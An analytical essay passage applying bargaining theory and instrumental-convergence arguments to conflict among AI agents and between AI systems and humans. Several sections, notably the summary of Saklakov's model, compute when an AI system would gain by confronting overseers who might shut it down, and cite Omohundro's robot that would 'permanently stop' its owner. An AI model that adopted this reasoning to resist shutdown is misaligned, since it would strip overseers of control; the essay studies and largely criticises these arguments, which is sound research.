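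Powell's alternative doesn't require either side to have secrets. Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A fight this year settles the division for both years, and each side again loses 10. A has a 0.3 chance of winning now, but everyone knows that its chance will rise to 0.9 next year.

1. Next year A could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it won't accept less. B can keep 20 at most.
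2. This year A can give B all 100 units and no more. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B.
3. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

So B attacks, and A expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Both would have done better with a 70–30 split in B's favour each year, which would give B 140 and A 60. A would willingly promise this today, but next year it could demand almost everything, and nothing would make it keep the promise.

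Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down in this way when what the rising side can secure by fighting (its power) grows by more than what a fight now would waste (the bargaining surplus). Here A's power grows by 30, from 50 to 80, and a fight would waste only 20.

As Fearon puts it, a declining state like B fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than an attack by A next year. A has good reason to limit its growth. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.75, A would insist on 65 next year, B could keep up to 135 over the two years, and a peaceful deal would be possible. A would then get at least 65 instead of 50.

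Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might reassure its adversaries if it seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage from AI. One option is to attach penalties to broken promises. In the example, a penalty of more than 70 would hold A to the 70–30 deal, since 70 is the most A could gain by breaking it. They doubt that ordinary reputational damage would be enough when the prize is dominance, and they add that a government's intentions may change once it has the power. They think restraint is more feasible if adversaries are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it.

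Powell shows that the same condition explains pre-emption. If striking first in the original dispute raised a side's chance of winning by 0.15, A could get 65 by striking first and B could get 45, so again no split would keep both from attacking. A side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

He also describes how defence itself can lead to war. Suppose two equally strong agents share 100 units a year for ten years, and each must spend 15 a year on guarding itself. Peace is worth 10 × (50 − 15) = 350 to each. If they fight, each loses 100 units and has an even chance of taking all 1,000 without needing a guard afterwards, so war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400. Both prefer war to guarded peace, though unguarded peace would give them 500 each. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the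 Soviet Union might push the United States into war. This argument is the best support so far for the claim that a defensive posture leads to a competitive one, but it depends on guarding taking up a large share of the agents' resources. If guarding took only 5 units a year, guarded peace would be worth 450 and the agents should keep it.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind don't explain how fighting solves a commitment problem. In Powell's basic model, a war eliminates one side, so the problem disappears by assumption. If both sides survive, the theory still has to explain why the promise that ends the war is more believable than the one that failed to prevent it.

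### When the prize cannot be divided

If A and B are fighting over something that only one of them can have, there may be no split between 50 and 70 to agree on. Fearon thinks this seldom explains why rivals fail to reach a bargain. Whoever gets the thing can compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere, or the two can take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia dons apparently did to allocate construction contracts among families. Few people in 1870 would have accepted two kings of Spain ruling in alternate years, but Fearon attributes that to politics and custom rather than to anything inherently indivisible about a throne.

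Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem. A fight over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one that wastes resources. If A and B instead drew lots with the same odds, A would expect 60 rather than 50 and B would expect 40 rather than 30. But the loser of the draw could still fight, and would usually want to.

### AI systems as parties to a bargain

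In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with those of humans. He argues that conflict between these systems and humans is unusually likely to become violent.

His first reason is disagreement about the odds. Nobody can convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory, and no earlier war of this kind exists to learn from. He concedes that both sides might be equally unsure, so he adds that AI systems and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data and that many humans will assume they can't lose. This is plausible, but by Fearon's standard it explains war through limits on reasoning and doesn't show why fully rational parties would fight.

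The argument from shifting power is stronger. AI capabilities can improve quickly and sometimes in jumps, and some of the things that humans and AI systems are most likely to bargain over are sources of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and humans become weaker in those negotiations if they let the system improve itself.

Goldstein also thinks that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because both had cities to lose, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory. This asymmetry would also hamper "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, because one side may be unable to respond in kind. His proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth and a physical territory for AI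 systems, perhaps in Antarctica.

Between two AI systems, the symmetry problem mostly disappears, because both have processes, stored data and access rights that the other can threaten or spare. Disagreement about the odds should also be less of a problem between copies of one model, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. Systems from competing companies could still have secrets and reasons to bluff. Shifting power remains a problem and may be worse, since a single upgrade could make a rival much stronger.

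Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among parties with partly opposed interests, that could be improved for one party without harming another. This includes lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars. Jesse Clifton, one of their co-authors, had set out a research agenda in 2020 on how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate, drawing on the same theory of bargaining. A major concern of this work is that agents able to cooperate may still insist on different terms. In 2021, Stastny, Clifton and colleagues trained learning agents on bargaining problems and found that agents with different notions of a fair outcome often failed to cooperate with one another.

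### Repetition as a substitute for an enforcer

A and B could settle most of these disputes if someone enforced their agreements. Without an enforcer, they may still keep their agreements if they expect to meet again. Suppose they repeatedly play the version of the server game in which attack is dominant, because attacking a restrained rival gives 5 rather than 3. Each values a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now. Each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round.

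An agent that keeps holding back gets 4 in every round, worth $4/(1-\delta)$ in total. One that attacks gets 5 now and 2 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

So an agent needs to give the next round only a third of the weight of this one. If it is perfectly patient, $\delta$ can instead stand for the chance that there will be a next round. The agreement holds only if nobody knows which round is the last. If the rivals knew, they would attack in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by attacking in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

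Mistakes can also break an agreement, because an agent that takes an accident for an attack will retaliate. More generous versions of tit for tat can keep one defection from setting off a long series of reprisals (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*).

Repetition cannot sustain cooperation if an attack removes the rival for good. Fearon's example is two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. On the server, an agent that destroyed its rival and then got 5 in every round would do better than one that got 4 in every round, however patient it was. A backup is a defensive measure that makes cooperation easier to sustain, because an agent that can restart can also retaliate.

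### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs could also read each other's code before choosing a move, which could work even if they meet only once. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can do this. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own and otherwise attacks. If both agents on the server submit it, each gets 4. A player that switched to any other program would meet an attack and get at most 2. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium between programs, although attack is dominant in the game itself. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program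 ends it even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with a program, now usually called FairBot, that holds back if it can prove that its rival will hold back against it. Two FairBots will hold back against each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots hold back. Their code guarantees that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true, and they can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a suitable formal system that proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" also proves $P$. Both programs therefore find a proof of $P$ and hold back. The two programs needn't have identical code, and FairBot never holds back against a rival that attacks it.

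A program could also simulate its rival and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other for ever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix in which each program holds back unconditionally with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its rival. Eventually one simulation holds back unconditionally, which ends the chain. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a rival that always attacked would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15, compared with 4 from cooperating. With three players, the simulations may never end, because each one starts nearly two more on average.

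Language models can already predict, to some extent, whether a program will cooperate by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. When models wrote their own programs, they relied on the rival's code mostly in the first round of submissions and afterwards responded more to how the rival had behaved.

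The experiment guaranteed that each agent ran the code it showed. Outside the experiment, an agent could show a peaceful program and run another. Publishing a language model's weights also wouldn't give FairBot the proof it needs, because the model's choices come from billions of these numbers and nobody can yet prove much about them. Full transparency may not always be necessary. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that cooperate if they are similar enough, but they would still need a measure of similarity that a hostile agent couldn't fake.

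### A disposition to keep agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made a related proposal about people. He compared "straightforward maximisers", who break an agreement whenever it pays, with "constrained maximisers", who keep agreements with those they expect to do the same. He argued that constrained maximisers get the benefits of cooperation more often because people can read one another's characters to some extent.

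His argument can be put in terms of the server. Let $h$ be the share of agents that are constrained, $m$ the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and hold back, and $f$ the chance that a straightforward agent fools a constrained one. All other meetings end in mutual attack. The constrained disposition then pays better when

$$2 + 2hm - 2(1-h)f > 2 + 3hf, \quad \text{that is, when } \frac{m}{f} > \frac{1}{h} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

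Constrained agents must recognise one another more than two and a half times as often as they get fooled if they make up half of all agents, and more than ten and a half times as often if they make up only a tenth.

Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit and other critics rejected that inference. They would say it might be rational to take a pill that makes one keep every promise, even though keeping some of those promises would be irrational. When it is time to act, breaking the agreement still yields 5 and keeping it yields 4. The objection matters less for a program that cannot change after its owner submits it, because the owner makes the only choice, but it applies fully to an agent that can rewrite itself.

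### Racing to commit first

None of these substitutes for an enforcer determines which agreement the agents will make. Patient agents in a repeated game can sustain many patterns of behaviour, including permanent mutual attack, and programs that read each other's code can support a similarly wide range of outcomes. In the dispute over 100 units, A and B would both accept any split between 50 and 70, but they prefer opposite ends of that range.

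The power to commit can even make things worse. Suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 69. That leaves B with 31, slightly better than the 30 it expects from a fight, so B should give in if it learns of the commitment in time. But B could just as well have committed first to letting A have no more than 51. Each gains by committing before the other, and if both commit without knowing what the other has done, they fight and get 50 and 30. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. He worried that agents would feel pressure to commit very early, before they had thought carefully or learned much about one another.

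An agent can use the same power of commitment to threaten harm unless its rival pays. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can also protect against such threats, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. A policy of refusal removes the reason to make the threat, but the defender has to make the policy known before the threat becomes irrevocable.

Conditional commitments are a partial solution. A could commit to accept 60 if B's program accepts 40, and to fight only if B demands more. This works if B has the same idea of a fair split, or at least waits to read A's program before committing itself. But if B waits, A may use the time to claim 69.

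## Do most goals give an agent a reason to weaken its rivals?

The conflicts described so far had specific causes, such as a shared server, a disputed prize or a fear of attack. According to another argument, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather power, so other agents are obstacles from the start.

In an early version of this idea, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them "unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a robot that only wants to play good chess. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it will try to get more of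 both. It also can't win games while unplugged. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), Omohundro wrote that if the robot believes its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it will develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist".

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with a very wide range of final goals. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would therefore often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. If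 Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* describes the danger as "not malice, but indifference", and compares such systems to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need fuel.

### From useful power to weaker rivals

The argument conflates three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will do so at their rivals' expense.

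The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point using practical reasons instead of moral ones. Being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much of his time and might fail.

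Only the third claim matters for rivals, and it needs still more support. An agent on the server that wants more computing power can write more efficient code, rent a second machine or kill its rival's processes. All three make it more powerful, but only the last weakens the rival. This difference is easy to miss in Omohundro's example, because the roboticist is certain to interfere. It is also easy to miss in a Scientific American example, where a coffee-fetching robot has an incentive to exterminate anyone who might get in its way. But a rival in the sense used here may not want to interfere.

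Bostrom saw part of the difficulty. His case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for an agent that faces no serious opposition. He granted that agents competing with others of similar power may not find such acquisition worthwhile. He also granted that strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### How an agent with random goals would choose

Tarsney (2025) gives a precise defence of the first claim, that power is useful, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's situation as a tree in which every path ends in a final outcome. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and these probabilities together form a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

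Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw favours no outcome, rules out no range of goals, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. He then asks which branch such an agent would take.

Suppose one branch leads only to outcome X and the other leads to a choice between X and Y. Ignoring agents that value X and Y equally, half of all random agents prefer Y and take the second branch. The other half prefer X, which they can get on either branch, so they toss a coin. In total, three quarters take the branch with more options. Survival also gives an agent more options, because a living agent can usually get the same result as if it had died by doing nothing, or it can act to get a different one.

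Some branches are better than others whatever the agent wants, because they let it make any outcome a little more likely. More money or computing power might have this effect, and almost every agent with randomly chosen goals would choose such a branch. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney therefore also compares branches after relabelling their outcomes, so that a choice among three outcomes can count as more powerful than a choice between two others.

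| The more powerful branch offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| Every lottery on the other branch, and some others | More likely than not to take it |
| An improvement on the other branch in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| After relabelling, every lottery on the other branch, and some others | At least as likely to take it as the other |
| After relabelling, an improvement in every direction | More likely than not to take it |

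This shows that power is a convergent goal in a modest sense. Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent will probably choose.

An example with three outcomes illustrates his proof. On the first branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50 percent each. On the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving the others at 20 percent each. An agent that would be content with two of the three is certain to get what it wants on the first branch and has an 80 percent chance on the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome has a 50 percent chance of getting it on the first branch and a 60 percent chance on the second. Which branch most random agents would choose therefore depends on whether most of them would be content with two outcomes or with only one, and someone who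 knows nothing about their goals can't tell.

Roughly speaking, guarding protects an agent against the worst outcomes, while a successful attack may make the best ones attainable. So an agent that is easy to please will tend to prefer guarding, and one that is hard to please may prefer to gamble on an attack. Both are seeking power, so we can't predict from a general tendency to seek power whether an agent will defend itself or compete.

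Tarsney thinks his results predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most agents would find that tempting unless they already had good prospects or the attempt had serious downsides. He expects the results to predict relatively little in a world with many powerful parties, which is where an agent has rivals, because no agent there can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

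He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza. If they are all so meek that they would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer. He doesn't work out when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

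### What a count of possible goals leaves out

Gallow asks a similar question about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with random desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So random desires alone don't make Sia more likely to prefer killing a rival's processes to leaving them running. Any bias has to come from how the choice affects Sia's later options, or from choices among three or more acts.

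Gallow finds three biases of this sort. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires and acts that allow more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025) disputes Bostrom's claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.) To illustrate the third bias, suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia's liking for each is an independent draw from the same distribution, the first is its favourite one time in ten, so Sia waits the other nine.

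Gallow doubts that Sia would also want to remove anybody who could end the game. Other agents keep presenting Sia with new decisions, so a world without them may contain fewer choices. Trying to remove them also leaves a lot to chance, because it is hard to predict how they will respond. And Sia can favor later choices without favoring survival. If the safe option ended the game and a round of Russian roulette led to further choices, Sia would tend to pick the roulette.

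Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what counts as an outcome. Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up, whereas Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about how it got there and might dislike having taken something from someone. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so a weak overall tendency to seek power may remain. That seems right for such agents, but we can infer little from it about an agent that somebody has trained for a purpose.

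Thorstad makes this last point against a set of theorems that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorems shuffle an agent's values among the states it could reach. Suppose, to simplify, that a patient agent will settle permanently in one of five states, one of which is being shut down. Shutdown is the favourite in only a fifth of the possible shufflings, so "most" such agents avoid it. Turner and colleagues went further and conjectured that patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but, as Thorstad points out, they gave no extended argument for this.

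He also shows how easily the count changes. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with twenty harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. By the same method, twenty out of twenty-four agents now end up in one of these states. A sophisticated agent would probably treat the twenty states as much the same and value them similarly, but in that case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Similarly, most ways of shuffling an honest woman's values would turn her into a robber, yet her upbringing and her capacity to learn explain her honesty, not luck.

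Thorstad is more hopeful about what training does for AI systems than his evidence allows. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible reasons. A good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act when given a task and the means to carry it out. But his criticism of the counting holds without this example.

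In January 2026, Turner drew a related distinction when he disputed the claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and not about the psychology of AI systems. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other. The building ensures that he can't have both, but it doesn't determine which he will choose, or whether he will leave the hallway at all. Similarly, the server determines whether an agent can kill its rival's processes and what it would gain, but whether the agent does so depends on how it generates plans and chooses among them. An agent that rejects harmful plans and keeps looking may succeed less often, and Turner accepts that this loss could be large, but whether an agent will accept that loss also depends on how it chooses.

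### Removing whoever can end the agent's activity

An agent may still have a reason to attack a party that really is dangerous to it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system whose human overseers may shut it down, which is close to the case of Omohundro's roboticist.

The system earns 1 unit of reward for every step in which it runs normally, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, like $\delta$ in the repeated server game. If it waits, the overseers shut it down with probability $p$ at each step, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it pays a single cost $C$, loses one step's reward and then runs undisturbed for ever. The two policies are worth

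$$V_{\text{wait}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\text{confront}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 percent risk per step, waiting is worth about 50.25 and confrontation 99 − $C$. The system should therefore confront its overseers if $C$ is less than 48.75 units, almost as much as it could expect from waiting. This threshold depends heavily on the system's patience. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the risk is 10 percent, it falls to about 3.7 units.

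Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and this does much of the work. Let $s$ be the chance of success, and suppose that a failed attempt yields nothing. Confrontation is then better only if

$$s > \frac{50.25 + C}{99}.$$

Even if the system gives up nothing by confronting the other side, it needs better than about a 51 percent chance of winning. If it gives up 20 units, it needs 71 percent. The required odds also depend on how dangerous the other side is. If the other side poses a 5 percent risk per step and confrontation again means giving up nothing, a 17 percent chance of winning would be enough. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the system would need 92 percent.

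A defensive measure can therefore remove the reason to attack. Suppose the threat comes from a rival program, and the agent can cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent by giving up 5 percent of its reward to maintain backups. Continuing with backups is then worth about 86 units, so even an attack that used up no reward would need an 87 percent chance of success to be the better choice. Saklakov's model includes only waiting and confrontation, so it leaves out this option, much like the simplest version of the server game.

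Saklakov also argues that peace is impossible if the system would lose nothing by confrontation, because the overseers will foresee this and shut it down first. But Saklakov keeps the risk of shutdown, $p$, fixed even when the overseers decide to trust the system. If they left it alone, $p$ would be zero, waiting would be worth 100, and a free and certain victory would be worth only 99. Peace would then be an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because when victory is free and certain, a shutdown risk of slightly more than one in ten thousand per step makes confrontation the better choice. Overseers would also find it hard to commit to never using the switch, and this kind of commitment problem can prevent a bargain.

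### What changes when there are several rivals

Saklakov conjectures that if one of several AI systems has something to gain from confrontation, it could destabilise the rest, but he proves nothing about cases with several AI systems.

His model gives some reason to expect the opposite, because defeating one rival no longer brings permanent safety. Suppose the 1 percent risk comes from two rivals, half a percent from each. An agent that removes one still faces the other, so even an attack that is certain to succeed is worth about 66 − $C$ instead of 99 − $C$. If the survivor becomes alarmed and twice as dangerous, the agent faces the same 1 percent risk as before and has lost the cost of the attack. A coalition of survivors would be worse. But an agent that expects a coalition to form anyway may want to strike before it does.

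An agent can also gain more by trading with a rival than by removing it. Suppose that each agent on the server must carry out two tasks to finish a unit of work. The first agent needs one hour for task A and five for task B, and its rival needs five for A and one for B. Working separately, each takes six hours per unit. If each does its faster task twice and they swap results, both finish a unit in two hours. If the first agent instead removed its rival and took over the rival's half of the processor, it would run twice as fast but still need three hours per unit.

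Convergence can therefore give agents a reason to cooperate, and philosophers argued this way long before anyone applied convergence to AI. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, recalls Kant's argument that agents with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls, like Bostrom, started from the idea that some goods are useful for almost any purpose. He concluded that people who didn't know their own place in society would agree on fair principles for distributing those goods.

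These arguments are only as strong as the agent's need for others. In the server example, the gain from exchange disappears if the agent learns to do task B in an hour. An AI system that could copy its rival's skills, or run more copies of itself, might soon have nothing to gain from exchange.

Even when a rival is useful as a trading partner, an agent may have reason to keep it poor. A weaker rival would expect to do worse in a fight, so it has to accept a smaller share in a bargain. This is probably the best general argument for weakening a rival that poses no threat, but it applies only when the agent wants a larger share, and not every goal requires one.

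### Absolute and relative goals

A goal is absolute if meeting it depends only on what the agent has or achieves, and relative if meeting it depends on how the agent compares with others. Finishing a job by Friday is an absolute goal, and finishing it before a rival does is a relative one.

Suppose two agents each have 50 units of processor time. The table shows how many units the first agent gains if 20 of its rival's units are destroyed, or if it takes them for itself.

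| The agent wants | 20 of the rival's units vanish | It takes 20 of the rival's units |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40 units | 0 | 0 |
| As many units as possible | 0 | 20 |
| As large a lead as possible | 20 | 40 |

The first agent in the table already has what it needs, so it has a reason to protect its 40 units but none to harm a rival that leaves them alone. Bostrom argued that even a limited goal might lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on using new resources to check that it had counted correctly. But he added that this holds only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside. Taking them from a rival that defends itself would mean a fight, which a tiny gain in certainty about the count will seldom justify.

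The agent that wants as much as possible would like its rival's resources but gets nothing from its rival's losses. If it can get the same 20 units more easily elsewhere, it should. How often it can depends on how scarce resources are.

Only the third agent gains directly from harm to its rival. It would put up to 20 units' worth of effort into destroying 20 units that it could never use. Such an agent may still need its rival in some form. For example, a robot that wants to win at chess needs an opponent.

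There is no special reason to expect most agents to have relative goals. In Tarsney's random draw, an agent is no more likely to want its rival to fail than to want it to succeed. Evolution may partly explain why humans care about rank, but that would be a different kind of explanation. An artificial agent may get a relative goal directly from its instructions. If its owner tells it to finish first, instead of just by Friday, it has a reason to care how the other job on the server is going.

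## Why does it not follow that what is rational will happen?

An agent told to finish first has a reason to slow its rival down, but it may never act on it. The argument that rivals are bound to compete needs a final step from what rational agents would do to what actual agents do. That step can fail because more than one act may be rational, because the agent's beliefs or aims may differ from those the argument assumes, or because the agent may not act rationally.

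### When reason allows more than one act

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what we can infer about a game if we assume only that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. This means that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. A choice is "rationalizable" if a player can defend it with a chain of beliefs in which no one is irrational.

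Both options on the server pass this test in the original game. An agent can justify attacking by saying that it expects its rival to attack, that the rival will attack because it expects an attack, and so on indefinitely. It can justify restraint in the same way.

The two agents may pick different chains. If the first expects restraint and the second expects an attack, the first holds back and gets 0 while the second attacks and gets 3. That outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, and the first agent will regret its choice, but neither agent reasoned badly. Bernheim concludes that rationality alone doesn't require anyone to play an equilibrium strategy. Even when a game has only one equilibrium, other choices can be rationalizable. In one of his examples, the only equilibrium gives each player 3, but each also has two other rationalizable options. Players who kept to those options and outguessed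 each other half the time would average 3.5.

Common knowledge of rationality sometimes does determine what agents will do, and the result can be peace as well as war. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never a best response, so only attack is rationalizable. But if both agents in the original server game have the guard worth 3.5, no belief can justify an attack. Agents that know each other to be rational then don't need the guard either, so only restraint is left.

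For games in between, Bernheim considers what else might lead the players to expect the same outcome. If the two agents talk first and agree to hold back, they will probably do so, though one could still attack because it expects the other to break the agreement, and could justify that expectation by supposing that the other expects the same of it. Convention may also help. In a puzzle Bernheim borrows from Schelling, two people must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two locals will go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a local and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to meet. Bernheim regards such questions as psychological. He doesn't think repetition answers them, because players who know they will meet again are playing a new, larger game, in which they again have to guess.

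### What the agents would have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' choices form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, but the conditions are demanding because each player must know its rival's choice before making its own.

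Their main result for two players assumes that the players know each other's estimates rather than each other's choices. If each player knows both sets of payoffs, that the other is rational, and how likely the other thinks each of the player's own options is, then those estimates must form an equilibrium.

In the server example, suppose the first agent thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to hold back, while the second thinks the first is only 50 percent likely to do so. Holding back is rational in this game only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too, so the first should hold back and the second should attack.

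- If the second agent learns of the first's estimate, it can work out that the first will hold back. It then does better to hold back too, and both get 4.
- If the first agent learns of the second's estimate instead, it can work out that an attack is coming. It then does better to attack, and both get 2.

The same kind of information leads to peace in one case and a fight in the other, depending on who receives it. Only three pairs of estimates can hold if both agents know them: both are certain of restraint, both are certain of attack, or both put the chance of restraint at exactly two-thirds. When the agents are certain, the theorem rules out an outcome in which only one attacks, but it doesn't determine whether both attack or both show restraint.

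A player might know a rival's estimate of what she will do. Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of the story. With three or more players, their theorem needs stronger assumptions. The players must share a common prior, so that their estimates differ only because they have different information, and the estimates must be common knowledge. One difficulty is that two players may disagree about what a third will do. But Aumann and Brandenburger also give an example in which the players agree about one another and still fail to reach an equilibrium under conditions like those for two players.

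These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger show how little confidence in each other the players need, using a game with one equilibrium worth 2 to each player and another worth 1. In one situation, each player knows what the other will do and they settle on the worse equilibrium, even though one of them thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational. An observer who sees two rivals attacking each other therefore can't infer that shared reasoning led them to it.

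### Mistaken beliefs and abandoned aims

Even when only one act is rational, which act that is depends on the agent's beliefs, and these can be false. Suppose the rival on the server was going to hold back, but the agent believes, because of a faulty log, that there is an even chance of attack. If the agent has the guard worth 3.5, it will use the guard and give up half a unit for protection it did not need. If it has no guard, it will attack and get 3 instead of 4, and its rival will lose a whole job.

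The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality distinguishes coherence among one's attitudes from responding well to the reasons one has. An agent misled by a faulty log is in much the same position as the drinker who mistook petrol for gin, and it would be odd to call either of them irrational for failing to act on a fact they didn't know.

An agent might instead have an accurate log and misread it. Its attack still fits its belief, but its evidence doesn't support that belief. Philosophers who equate rationality with coherence need not fault the agent, while those who also require a sound response to evidence do. Which definition we use matters a lot to the argument about rivals. If "rational" means only coherent, a paranoid agent can be rational too, and even if we proved that rational agents arm themselves, we would learn little about whether they had anything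 to fear.

An agent can change its aims as well as its beliefs. On the wide-scope view, an agent that intends an end and believes some means is necessary can restore coherence by giving up the end. According to Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, rationality requires that *if* you intend an end and believe a means is necessary to it, you intend the means. It doesn't follow that once you intend the end, you have a reason to take the means. Broome compares this inference to the fallacy about necessity that Swartz illustrated with his brother Paul.

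He also rejects an attempt to rescue the inference by treating each way of satisfying a requirement as something one has reason to do. You may have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could achieve that by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have no reason at all to kill yourself. In the same way, an agent that wants the server to itself and thinks it must destroy its rival to get it could become coherent by destroying the rival or by wanting less. That doesn't give it a reason to destroy the rival. (Broome leaves open whether we always have a reason to be coherent in the first place.)

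Defenders of the narrow-scope view reply that these ways out are not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on wide-scoping, giving up the end can look more like escaping from the requirement than complying with it. Giving up the belief about the means looks worse still, because an agent that stops believing it must fight just because it would rather not is thinking wishfully. Defenders of the wide-scope view answer that separate rules determine which attitudes one may base on which. That seems a fair answer, since a requirement of coherence can permit each way out while other rules forbid wishful thinking.

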